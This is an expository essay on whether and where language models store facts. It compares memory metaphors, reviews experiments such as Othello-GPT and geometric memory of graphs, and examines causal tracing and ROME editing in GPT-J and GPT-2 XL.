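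Mitchell (2021) argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that shorthand can shape how specialists think without their noticing, in reply to the usual defence that such words are only shorthand and specialists know what they mean. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) are more favourable to metaphors in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*. They point out that "memorization" has precise definitions in machine learning, and that even an imperfect metaphor can help by showing where it stops fitting. That seems right for a word with an agreed measurement, but "stored" has none when it describes a fact in a layer, so McDermott's advice still applies.

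### Seven predictions

Together, the three memory metaphors suggest seven predictions. A knowledge base implies all seven, a lookup table implies six, and an associative memory implies none without qualification.

| Prediction | Lookup table | Associative memory | Knowledge base | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact has a location | Yes | Only the matrix as a whole | Yes | The model still gives the answer after an experimenter replaces the weights at that location |
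| A small unit holds it | Yes | No, each pair is spread over the matrix | Yes | The answer survives the removal of every small unit that researchers propose |
| The memory returns only what someone entered | Yes | No, a new key returns a blend | Yes, though a query can combine entries | The model correctly answers inputs unlike any in its training data |
| Every question about the fact uses the same entry | No, each input has its own entry | Only if the questions produce similar keys | Yes | After an edit, one wording gets the new answer and another gets the old one |
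| An engineer can change it alone | Yes | Only if its key is at right angles to the others | Yes | Careful edits keep changing answers about other facts |
| Deleting it removes it | Yes, for that input | Not reliably | Yes | The answer returns with a new wording, or after retraining on unrelated text |
| Failure to retrieve it means it is absent | Yes, for that input | No, crosstalk can hide it | Yes | The model fails on one prompt but succeeds on another that doesn't give the answer away |

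If a model still answers correctly without certain weights, the fact can't have been stored only there. Losing the answer is weaker evidence that the fact was there, because the damage may have blocked a signal from somewhere else. The associative-memory metaphor also allows a fact to be spread across layers, since several layers could each supply part of the answer "Seattle".

Researchers can call a fact "stored" without locating it in a small unit. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) describes facts as stored but dispersed across many neurons, and proposes sparse-autoencoder features as better units. The paper may be right, but anyone who predicts that a fact is stored in a small unit should say in advance whether they mean a neuron or a feature. Otherwise no failed search could count against the prediction. An associative memory can also have small units in the special case where each key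 activates a single neuron, whose output weights then hold only one value.

If a model correctly answers inputs unlike any in its training data, defenders of the lookup-table view can reply that the table is fuzzy. Yetman describes a toy translator that sorts English words by their pairs of letters. It has entries for "cat" and "kitten" but none for "kitty". Because "kitty" shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", the translator returns *chaton*, the French for kitten. In Yetman's view, such a table already relies on internal stand-ins for features of words, so it is not an alternative to representation. The fuzzy version also no longer supports the prediction that a memory returns only what someone entered. A memory in which similar inputs retrieve the same output is close to an associative memory.

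Whether every question uses the same entry depends on how the memory finds things. A lookup table lists inputs, so "Where is the Space Needle?" and "Which city has the Space Needle?" need an entry each. In an associative memory, two wordings reach the same pair if they produce similar keys. The reversed question, which starts from Seattle, is different. The two-landmark memory with Seattle and Paris can answer it, but only if someone multiplies by the transposed matrix:

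$$W^\top \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying Seattle's value by the transpose of *W* gives the Space Needle's key. A feed-forward layer multiplies only by *W*, so the matrix can contain information that the layer cannot use to get from Seattle to the Space Needle.

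An engineer also can't change one fact alone in this memory, because an edit that moves the Space Needle's reading moves the Eiffel Tower's 0.6 times as much. In a language model, a single edit with side effects is weak evidence, because the editing method may be at fault. The prediction is in doubt only if the best available methods keep causing side effects.

Deletion can fail even when the engineer subtracts the right pair. Suppose the memory also stores the Louvre, with the key (0, 1) and the value for Paris. After the engineer subtracts the Eiffel Tower's pair, the Eiffel Tower's key returns 0.6 of Seattle and 0.8 of Paris, so the memory still returns the right city, now because of the Louvre's pair.

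Cooper and colleagues mention that some people use "regurgitation" for a model's ability to output its training data and "memorization" for the model containing a copy, whether or not it ever outputs that copy. In those terms, a prompt that fails to retrieve training data is evidence about regurgitation. Someone who takes the failure as evidence about memorization has assumed that the model works like a table or a database, and may also mistake blocked access for deletion.

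Evidence that facts overlap counts against the lookup table and the knowledge base but not against the associative memory, which already implies overlap. That makes the associative memory safer to believe but less informative, since many other distributed arrangements would overlap too. Its supporters need a prediction that could fail. They could predict that an edit does most harm to the facts whose keys are most similar to the edited fact's key. At the output of the edited matrix, this follows from the algebra whatever the layer contains. The prediction could fail for the model's final answers, because later layers could correct some errors and enlarge others.

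### Splitting a claim about the Space Needle

Published descriptions often combine several of these predictions. *Truth Neurons* (2025), for example, says that Geva and colleagues "proved" that feed-forward layers serve as key-value memories storing knowledge. It says later researchers found "knowledge neurons" linked to specific facts and manipulated them to make targeted edits. This summary includes claims about layers, about small units and about changing facts one at a time. The word "proved" is accurate only for the key-value arithmetic. *Truth Neurons* also cites work suggesting that the idea of knowledge neurons may be an oversimplification.

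A reader can take such a claim apart by rewriting it without the memory words and listing everything that the rewritten version needs in order to be true. The next step is to set aside whatever the architecture guarantees, and to write down what observation would count against each remaining item. Take the sentence "The Space Needle's city is stored in the middle feed-forward layers." For GPT-J, it makes at least these claims:

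1. The model answers "Seattle" because of its weights, and not because the prompt gives the answer away.
2. The weights supply the tower's location, which is more than a tendency to produce "Seattle" whenever the Space Needle comes up.
3. The relevant weights are in feed-forward layers and not in attention layers.
4. They are in the middle blocks.
5. They contain the information, and don't just control whether information from elsewhere gets through.
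6. No other part of the network contains enough to give the answer.

The word "stored" also suggests the last four predictions in the table: that other wordings use the same weights, that an engineer can change the fact alone, that deletion removes the fact, and that the fact is absent if a prompt fails to retrieve it. The sentence therefore contains ten claims, but none of them is that a small unit holds the fact, since even one of these layers has thousands of neurons.

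The claims can fail separately. The weights might contain the city but be impossible to edit cleanly. An edit might also work at a layer that never held the original answer, because a strong enough push towards "Paris" can outweigh "Seattle" regardless of where "Seattle" came from.

A network could favour "Seattle" after a prompt about the Space Needle because it stores the tower's location, or merely because it associates the two names. To test this, an experimenter could compare how strongly it favours "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" and after "The Space Needle opened in the year". The comparison has to be made at the final token, because the activations at "le", the last token of "Needle", are computed before the prompts differ. If the middle layers supply the city at "le", some later part of the network has to select what the question needs. A claim about storage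 should therefore name the token position as well as the layer.

A prediction about "middle" layers also needs to specify which layers count as middle. By default, Meng and colleagues edit GPT-J at layer 6, which is in the first quarter of the model's 28 layers. Unless researchers name a range before the experiment, almost any result between the first and last layers could pass as confirmation.

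## Checking whether a model works as a lookup table

A lookup table returns only what someone entered, which makes it the easiest of the memory metaphors to test. Some people say a whole language model is a table that pairs stretches of text with continuations. Others say only that a model uses a table for arbitrary facts, such as the capital of Peru, because it couldn't work them out from a rule. These claims need separate evidence, since a system that isn't a table can still contain one, as a navigation program does when it calculates routes but looks up street names.

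### A machine made of recorded conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the classic example of a lookup table that can hold a conversation. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because typing speed is limited. The programmers keep the conversations in which the second speaker's replies make sense, and record them on tape. To make the personality consistent, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

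The machine that uses the tape is very simple. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on.

This machine could keep up a sensible conversation for an hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He considers the objection that the same could be said of any machine, since programmers are behind everything it does. He replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could produce answers its designers never thought of. By contrast, if the tape machine makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of it for that very conversation.

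Block argued against the view that a capacity for sensible conversation is enough for intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, rejects his argument and claims that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. But if Block is right that a table could in principle hold any conversation, fluent conversation alone can't show that a language model isn't a lookup table.

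A lookup table can answer only the prompts it has entries for, so its size offers a way to test whether a language model works as one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but a language model computes probabilities for any of them. Even the largest models have only trillions of weights, so at roughly one association per weight, a model could have entries for only a minute fraction of possible prompts. If it works as a table, it should fail on prompts outside that fraction.

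The cognitive scientists Gallistel and King wrote in 2009 that systems based on look-up tables "only give back what has been already put in" (quoted in Yetman). For example, a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Gallistel and King also describe experience as rewiring a neural machine to implement a new look-up table, which would give neural networks the same limitation.

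Critics of language models have made similar claims, though it isn't always clear how literally they mean them. In 2021 Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from its training data. Yetman points out that this may describe only the task of producing likely combinations of words, which a model could do by many methods. The description conflicts with his view only if it means that the model draws its output from a stored table. Dentella and colleagues (2024) are more definite, writing that language models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns".

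### Othello and colours

Yetman argues against the lookup table view using two experiments that tested models on unfamiliar inputs. In one, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on millions of records of the board game Othello. The records listed only moves, such as A4 and E6, with nothing about the rules or the board. At its best, the model chose a legal next move 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, which maps every way a game can go. On ordinary games, which included positions from the missing quarter, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal.

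A table of past games would have had no entries for those positions, so the result is strong evidence against a table of that kind, but weaker evidence about what the model did instead. Yetman argues that behaviour can't settle how the model did it. If a driver reaches a school by an unfamiliar route, she may have used a map, or she may have taken every right turn and got there by luck.

In a follow-up, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a feature from activations, to classify each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then added a vector to the residual stream to change one square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is better evidence than the high score because it shows that the moves depended on an internal representation of the board. They also found that, late in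 a game, the model often computed its move before it had computed the board. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so predicting a legal move hardly depends on who holds the other squares.

In the other experiment, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a pre-trained GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, such as (255, 165, 0) for orange, all from a limited part of the spectrum. They then asked it to name colours from a different part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time.

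The model might have remembered these codes from its training data. Patel and Pavlick therefore "rotated" the colours, so that every code had a new name but the colours kept their distances and directions from one another. The training data probably did not contain these pairings, yet the model scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the names at random, which destroyed the relations between colours, the score fell to 13 per cent.

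The similar scores of 34 and 36 per cent suggest that the model didn't succeed by remembering codes. The drop to 13 per cent shows that it was using the relations between the colours. It still failed almost two-thirds of the time, though the marking was strict enough that "wine" counted as wrong if the listed answer was "dark red".

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because much harder tests exist. The experiments' designers had to work to find questions whose answers weren't already in the training data. When a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, nobody could have entered the proof beforehand. A proof is also easier to judge than a conversation, since a computer can check every step.

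Such a proof rules out an exact table for the whole model, but the model may still have found each step because it resembled steps in older proofs. Some critics now defend a looser view of this kind.

### Approximate retrieval

According to Yetman, Kambhampati (2024) describes language models as doing "approximate retrieval", and Saba (2024) compares them to fuzzy hash tables. An ordinary hash table sorts its entries into buckets so a program has to search only one. In the fuzzy version, similar inputs go into the same bucket and get similar outputs, so the table can respond to an input it doesn't contain.

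Yetman's toy translator works like this when it matches "kitty" to "kitten" and returns *chaton*. But "kitchen" shares as many letter pairs with "kitten" as "kitty" does ("ki", "it" and "en"), so the translator would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*.

Approximate retrieval explains a correct answer only if the system uses the right kind of similarity. In Othello, two games can reach the same board through the same moves in a different order, but a single changed move can make later moves illegal. A system that matched lists of moves by overall resemblance would often choose the wrong continuation. To choose legal moves reliably, it would have to group games by the state of the board.

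A system that groups games this way represents the board. Yetman gives essentially this answer to Kambhampati and Saba, since he counts similarity buckets as representations.

Whether that answer works depends on what counts as a representation. Yetman counts an internal state as a representation if it carries information about a feature, the system can use that information, using it makes robust behaviour related to the feature possible, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. By this standard, the translator's buckets represent spelling but not meaning. Othello-GPT's internal board also qualifies, because changing it changes the model's moves. So Yetman is right that the buckets are representations, but this is little evidence of a model's abilities until someone also establishes what they represent.

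The retrieval view can still make useful predictions. If a model judges similarity by surface wording, it should fail on a problem that looks like a familiar one but needs a different answer. Researchers can test this one task at a time, as long as they say beforehand what kind of similarity they mean. Otherwise they can explain any success by saying the problem was similar enough to an old one, and any failure by saying it wasn't.

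In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning it keeps a compressed and inexact copy of its text. Yetman accepts that language models compress their training data, but sees compression as a way for representations to form.

### Tables inside a larger computation

Yetman concludes only that language models don't always work by table look-up. He accepts that they sometimes do, and cites evidence that memorisation is more common in larger models and for text that appears often in the training data. A model may complete a famous quotation from memory and then work out the answer to a new question, so testing it on one kind of prompt provides little evidence of how it handles the other.

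Table-like parts can also contribute to answers that no table contains. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found what they called lookup table features. One of these is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers that end in 5. A separate route estimates the sum. Together, the last digit and the estimate give 95.

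A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and it applies to numbers of any length. It can therefore help with sums the model has never seen, while other parts of the network supply the rest of the answer. "The model uses a lookup table for addition" is true of this part of the process, but it does not imply that the model can add only the numbers in its training data.

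*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) lists several designs that build large key-value stores into a model's layers. In an ordinary transformer, any lookup table in the layers has to arise through training.

### Two ways to memorise a graph

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can memorise arbitrary pairs without storing them as entries in a table. Arbitrary facts seem to be the best case for a table, because nothing about the name "Peru" implies "Lima" and a model has to memorise the pair.

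The facts are represented as a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them. A railway map is a graph in which stations are nodes and tracks are links. The network receives one node, *u*, and gives every other node *v* a score, written *f*(*u*)[*v*]. It has memorised the graph when the nodes linked to *u* get the highest scores.

One way to achieve this is associative memory:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(u,v)} \Phi(u)\,\Phi(v)^\top$$

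Here Φ(*u*) is the embedding of node *u*, and the sum runs over all the links. The matrix is a sum of outer products, as in Kohonen's memory. The embeddings are random or at right angles, so they contain no information about the graph and cause little crosstalk. A pair of nodes gets a high score only if the training data linked them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore call this a lookup table, even though the matrix doesn't store each link in a separate place.

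The alternative is what they call geometric memory. In its simplest form it has no matrix between the embeddings:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

The positions of the embeddings now contain the facts. Linked nodes lie close together, and nodes several links apart also have related positions. The score reflects how near two nodes are in the whole graph, even if they never appeared together in training.

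Suppose two railway lines leave a central station, one through A1, A2 and A3 and the other through B1, B2 and B3. The training data contain only pairs of neighbouring stations, and the network must name the first station on the line that ends at A3. In an associative memory, A3 has a score of about zero with both A1 and B1, because the data link it to neither. The network would have to go from A3 to A2 and then from A2 to A1. In a geometric memory, all the A stations might lie near (1, 0) and all the B stations near (0, 1). A3 then scores about 1 with A1 and about 0 with B1, so a single comparison gives the answer.

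Theorists still often study factual recall with the associative version. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), for example, describes an associative memory as a trainable matrix that maps between fixed input and output embeddings. Fixing the embeddings makes it easier to isolate storage and retrieval, but also rules out geometric memory, because the embeddings can't move into useful positions.

### Finding unseen paths

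Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested trained networks on a much larger version of the railway map, called a path-star graph, to find out which kind of memory the networks use. In this graph, thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. The largest graph for which they report success had 10,000 paths and about 50,000 nodes.

The researchers trained the network on every link in this graph, in both directions, so that it would memorise the whole graph in its weights rather than read it from the prompt. For 75 per cent of the paths, they also trained it to produce the path from the centre outwards when given the last node. They then tested it on the other 25 per cent, whose links it had seen only one at a time.

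The first node after the centre is the difficult one to find. Once the network has that node, it can find each later one by following a memorised link. To find the first node, it has to work out which of the 10,000 paths ends at the given node, and a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. In the strictest version of the test, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the network to produce only this first node and gave it no feedback on the rest of the path.

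This should be extremely hard to learn with an associative memory. The network would have to follow several links backwards before producing any output, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. Training usually works by improving on partial success, but a chain with one wrong step would score no better than any other wrong chain. Transformers do fail at a version that looks easier, doing no better than guessing when the prompt lists all the links of a small graph with only a few paths to choose from.

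Yet when the graph was in the weights, the network predicted the first node of unseen paths with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Mamba, a type of network that doesn't use attention, also succeeded. The embeddings may explain how, since they placed the first and last nodes of a path closer to each other than to the nodes of other paths, as in the railway example.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained the transformer with its embeddings frozen at their random starting values. It failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. This supports their view that the network normally relies on the positions of the embeddings, but they call the evidence preliminary because a different training procedure might have succeeded.

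A table of links contains enough information to work out these paths, but not the answers themselves. The network therefore did more than return what someone entered, even though it had to memorise every link as an arbitrary fact.

### Possible causes of the geometry

The path-finding examples might have caused the geometry by rewarding the network for grouping the nodes of a path. To check, the researchers trained a network only on individual links. Nodes from the same path still ended up close together. After brief training to find the first node, this network reached high accuracy on unseen paths, but the accuracy usually collapsed soon afterwards.

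On small graphs, the same networks could memorise every link associatively when the researchers froze the embeddings, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the result either. An associative memory's storage grows with the number of links, and a geometric one's grows with the number of nodes. A path-star graph has almost equal numbers of each, so the geometric version needs about as much storage as the associative one.

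On a tiny path-star graph, associative storage formed in 2 training steps, while geometric storage took about 100. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because if training simply settled on whichever solution it could reach first, the network should have used the associative one.

The size of this gap depends on the set-up. The 2-step run used frozen embeddings, a very wide network and a high learning rate, so each step changed the weights a lot. In a narrower network with a lower learning rate, associative storage took roughly 500 steps. Geometric storage took about 200 steps at lower learning rates and didn't form at the highest one. The experiments show that associative storage can form much faster than geometric storage, but not that it always does.

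Noroozizadeh and colleagues found part of an explanation by studying a simpler network that has only embeddings and no layers in between, so it can't use ordinary associative storage. Training gradually removed most of the directions in which the embeddings varied and kept the few that describe the overall shape of the graph. This suggests how links between neighbours can produce a map of the whole, but it doesn't explain why a deeper network learns the map rather than the table, and the paper's title says the reason is unclear.

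One small network, however, stored its graph purely associatively when its embeddings started with larger random values and the learning rate was low. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers usually mix associative and geometric storage, because the simpler network produced much tidier geometry than transformers did. They have no way to measure how much of each a deep network uses.

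They are also cautious about language models. They trained small or medium-sized networks from scratch on symbols. For the large graphs, training had to include every link in both directions, whereas ordinary text may state a fact in only one. Most of their results come from one kind of graph, and accuracy was lower on a harder kind with branching paths. They also note that the associative view is enough to explain how transformers handle unrelated facts. A geometric memory is useful when facts connect, as stations on a line do, and a list of capitals has far fewer such connections.

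### Facts in the embeddings

Facts about landmarks or people differ in form from links in a graph because each subject has several relations, such as a birthplace and an occupation. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied facts of this form. They generated up to 16 random facts about each of 4,096 artificial subjects and trained a one-layer transformer to answer questions about them.

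They found that a subject's embedding held all the answers about that subject as a sum of vectors. If the Space Needle were one of the subjects, its embedding would combine a vector for Seattle with a vector for 1962, the year it opened. The feed-forward layer then selected the part that answered the question.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the feed-forward layer had memorised any facts itself. After training, they froze the layer and replaced all the facts with new random ones. They calculated new subject embeddings that held the new answers in the same format as the old ones, and did no further training. If the layer had been a table of subjects and answers, it should have failed, but the network answered many of the new questions correctly. The layer had learned to pick out a birthplace or an occupation from any embedding in the right format.

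Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, with this kind of storage, the number of embedding dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to *R* log *N*, where *N* is the number of subjects and *R* is the number of relations. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions. In their experiments, networks with trainable embeddings followed this pattern. When the embeddings were frozen and the feed-forward layer had a fixed width, the number of dimensions had to grow roughly in proportion to the number of subjects.

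The total number of weights is about the same either way, because each subject needs its own embedding. The network still has a lookup table, the table of embeddings before the feed-forward layer, and each row holds several facts added together.

It is harder to say whether language models do the same. A name like "Space Needle" consists of several tokens and has no row of its own, so a combined vector would have to form in later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for one in pre-trained models by fitting a linear readout, a probe that multiplies the activations at the last token of each subject's name by a matrix. For facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that the models had already learned, the readout ranked the right answer first 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always choosing the most common answer.

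This shows that the activations often contain the answer in a simple form, but not how it got there. A feed-forward layer that looked up "Seattle" and added it to the residual stream would produce the same result. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pre-trained models is only correlational.

A model's mistakes may be more informative. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks too small for all the facts, about 80 per cent of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as an occupation instead of a birthplace. At similar accuracy, such errors made up 84 per cent of the mistakes with trainable embeddings and 39 per cent with frozen ones. The same comparison could help distinguish the two kinds of storage in language models, but Ravfogel and colleagues leave that test to future work.

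## Checking whether a fact is stored in a particular layer

A probe that reads "Seattle" from a model's activations doesn't show which weights produced it. To find out, researchers damage or replace part of the computation and see whether the answer changes. Most claims that a layer stores a fact rely on causal tracing, which restores activations, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites weights. Meng and colleagues introduced these two interventions together.

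### Causal tracing

In causal tracing, an experimenter corrupts a prompt, restores one part of the model's original computation, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. This takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves all the activations. When Hase and colleagues did this with "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gave "Seattle" its probability of 0.923.
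2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again but copies one saved activation back in, such as the stream vector at "le" after layer 15. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture of clean and noisy vectors.

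The indirect effect of a restored activation is the rise in probability from the corrupted run to the restored run. If restoring one vector brought "Seattle" back to 0.5, its indirect effect would be 0.499, or about 54 per cent of the probability the noise had removed.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring it at the prompt's last token in the final layers also raised the probability a great deal, as expected, because the model is about to turn that vector into its answer.

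They then restored the output of only one kind of layer at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6.

In a further test, they restored the stream at a low layer but held the later feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values, and the restored vector lost its effect. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values made no comparable difference. A restored vector in the low layers therefore helps only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it.

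Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers recognise the subject and add its properties to the stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The traces fit this account well, but they would also fit one in which the middle layers only identify which landmark "Space Needle" refers to, and other layers supply the city. To test whether the weights of these middle layers hold facts, Meng and colleagues tried to write a fact into one of them.

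### Writing a fact with ROME

ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, *W*, as an associative memory of the kind Kohonen described. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that leads the model to output "Paris".

To get the key, *k*₁, the program places "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts and averages the neuron responses at the last token of the name. To get the value, *v*₁, it searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search also penalises vectors that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

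The matrix currently returns *Wk*₁, so it's wrong by *v*₁ − *Wk*₁. The edit has to add a matrix Δ*W* that turns *k*₁ into exactly this error. The outer product of the error with some vector *u* does so if *u*ᵀ*k*₁ = 1, because then

$$(v_1 - Wk_1)\,u^\top k_1 = v_1 - Wk_1$$

Many vectors meet this condition. The shortest is *k*₁ divided by its squared length, and choosing it keeps the total change to the weights as small as possible. The result is

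$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}$$

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give ROME's update in this simplified form. They point out that it is exact for the edited fact but does nothing to protect other facts in the same matrix. Any other key *k*₂ now returns its old reading plus

$$\Delta W k_2 = \frac{k_1^\top k_2}{k_1^\top k_1}\,(v_1 - Wk_1)$$

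In the memory with two landmarks, the Space Needle's key (1, 0) returned (1, 0.6), where the first number stands for Seattle and the second for Paris. The engineer wants it to return (0, 1), so the error is (−1, 0.4). The edited matrix is

$$W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

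The Space Needle's key now returns exactly (0, 1). But the edit also unintentionally changed the output for the Eiffel Tower's key, (0.6, 0.8), from (0.6, 1) to (0, 1.24). Paris still has the higher score, so a test that checks only the top answer would miss the change. For other landmarks, the top answer may change. A key close to the Space Needle's, such as (0.96, 0.28), went from returning (0.96, 0.8), which means Seattle, to returning (0, 1.184), which means Paris.

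The full version of ROME reduces this problem. It replaces *k*₁ in the formula with *C*⁻¹*k*₁, except where *k*₁ appears in the error and at the end of the denominator:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,(C^{-1}k_1)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_1)^\top k_1}$$

Here *C* summarises which directions other keys usually take, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. If *C* is computed from the two landmark keys, the Eiffel Tower's reading stays at exactly (0.6, 1). The third landmark still moves to Paris, with a reading of (0.21, 1.1), because its key wasn't used to compute *C*. Even a *C* computed from every key couldn't keep all their readings unchanged if there were many more keys than dimensions.

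### Why a successful edit looked like proof

Meng and colleagues tested ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements such as the Space Needle being in Paris. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one for almost every edited prompt and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the right answer was more probable than the false one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

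Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the traces peaked. Two quite different methods had given about the same location. They concluded that they understood not only "*where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

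This inference is reasonable because the traces predicted where an edit should work, and that prediction could have failed. But ROME searches for any vector that makes the model output "Paris", so it can succeed even if the layer never contained "Seattle". Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. If they are right, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can hold the new fact, but not whether it held the original one.

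The comparison also used averages over many facts. Layer 18 could be a good place to edit most facts, and layer 15 a good place to restore most of them, even if neither layer is related to where a particular fact is stored. Testing for such a relationship requires tracing and editing each fact individually.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the feed-forward outputs around a given layer. They then edited the fact at that layer with ROME and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the false answer. They did both at nine layers, from the first to the last.

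If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best where tracing effects are largest. At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was −0.13, so edits were very slightly less successful where tracing effects were larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicts a successful edit. The R² of a regression is the share of the variation in success that it accounts for, from 0 to 1. A regression using only the choice of edited layer had an R² of 0.947. Adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.948.

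| What the regression predicts | Layer only | Tracing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME replaces the right answer with a false one | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| The same, for the 74 facts whose traces concentrate in a few layers | 0.927 | 0.020 | 0.929 |
| ROME's false answer carries over to paraphrases | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Fact Forcing, by fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |
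| Fact Forcing, with ROME | 0.422 | 0.004 | 0.425 |

The figure of 0.947 needs care because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from failures at that one layer. With most scores near the maximum, tracing had little left to predict. The paraphrase results are a better test in this respect because the choice of layer explains only 28 per cent of the variation, but tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

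To test whether facts are spread over so many layers that every edit hits part of the right one, Hase and colleagues looked only at the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. They found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success. The result also held with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

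They then changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. In the closest version, Fact Forcing, the experimenter adds noise to the subject, as in the corrupted run, and changes the weights until the model gives the right answer despite the noise. For the Space Needle, this means making GPT-J output "Seattle" even though the noise obscures which landmark the prompt names. This edit has the same input and goal as causal tracing, though nobody would need it in practice.

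In Fact Forcing, tracing and editing were related. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned five layers, training them further on the new task, adding the tracing effect raised the R² by 3.2 percentage points. For ROME, the gain was only 0.3 points. Even so, an engineer would do better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

### Restoring, editing and storing

People who say that a fact is "located" in a layer may mean that restoring a state there helps the model output the fact, that the fact can be edited there, or that it is stored there.

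Suppose a lamp goes out because somebody has cut a cable. The owner can bring the light back by reconnecting the cable in the hallway or by wiring a battery to the lamp in the attic, but can't learn from either repair where the power station is.

The residual stream vector at the token "le" after layer 15 contains everything the first 15 layers have added. Restoring it therefore shows that useful information had arrived by then, but not which layer it came from. Restoring a feed-forward output is a more specific test, but that output still depends on what earlier layers passed in.

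Successfully editing a fact at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there, because the edit may add information the layer didn't have. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers across five or ten others. They hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do.

In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before and after the edit, they converted the residual stream after each layer into a ranking of likely next words. Before the edit, "South" reached the top at layer 42, and no word connected with South Africa entered the top ten before layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already at the top by layer 24. If ROME had simply replaced an old record with a new one, the new answer should have appeared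 at about the same depth as the old one. In this one case, the edit seems instead to have added a strong early signal that later layers did not override.

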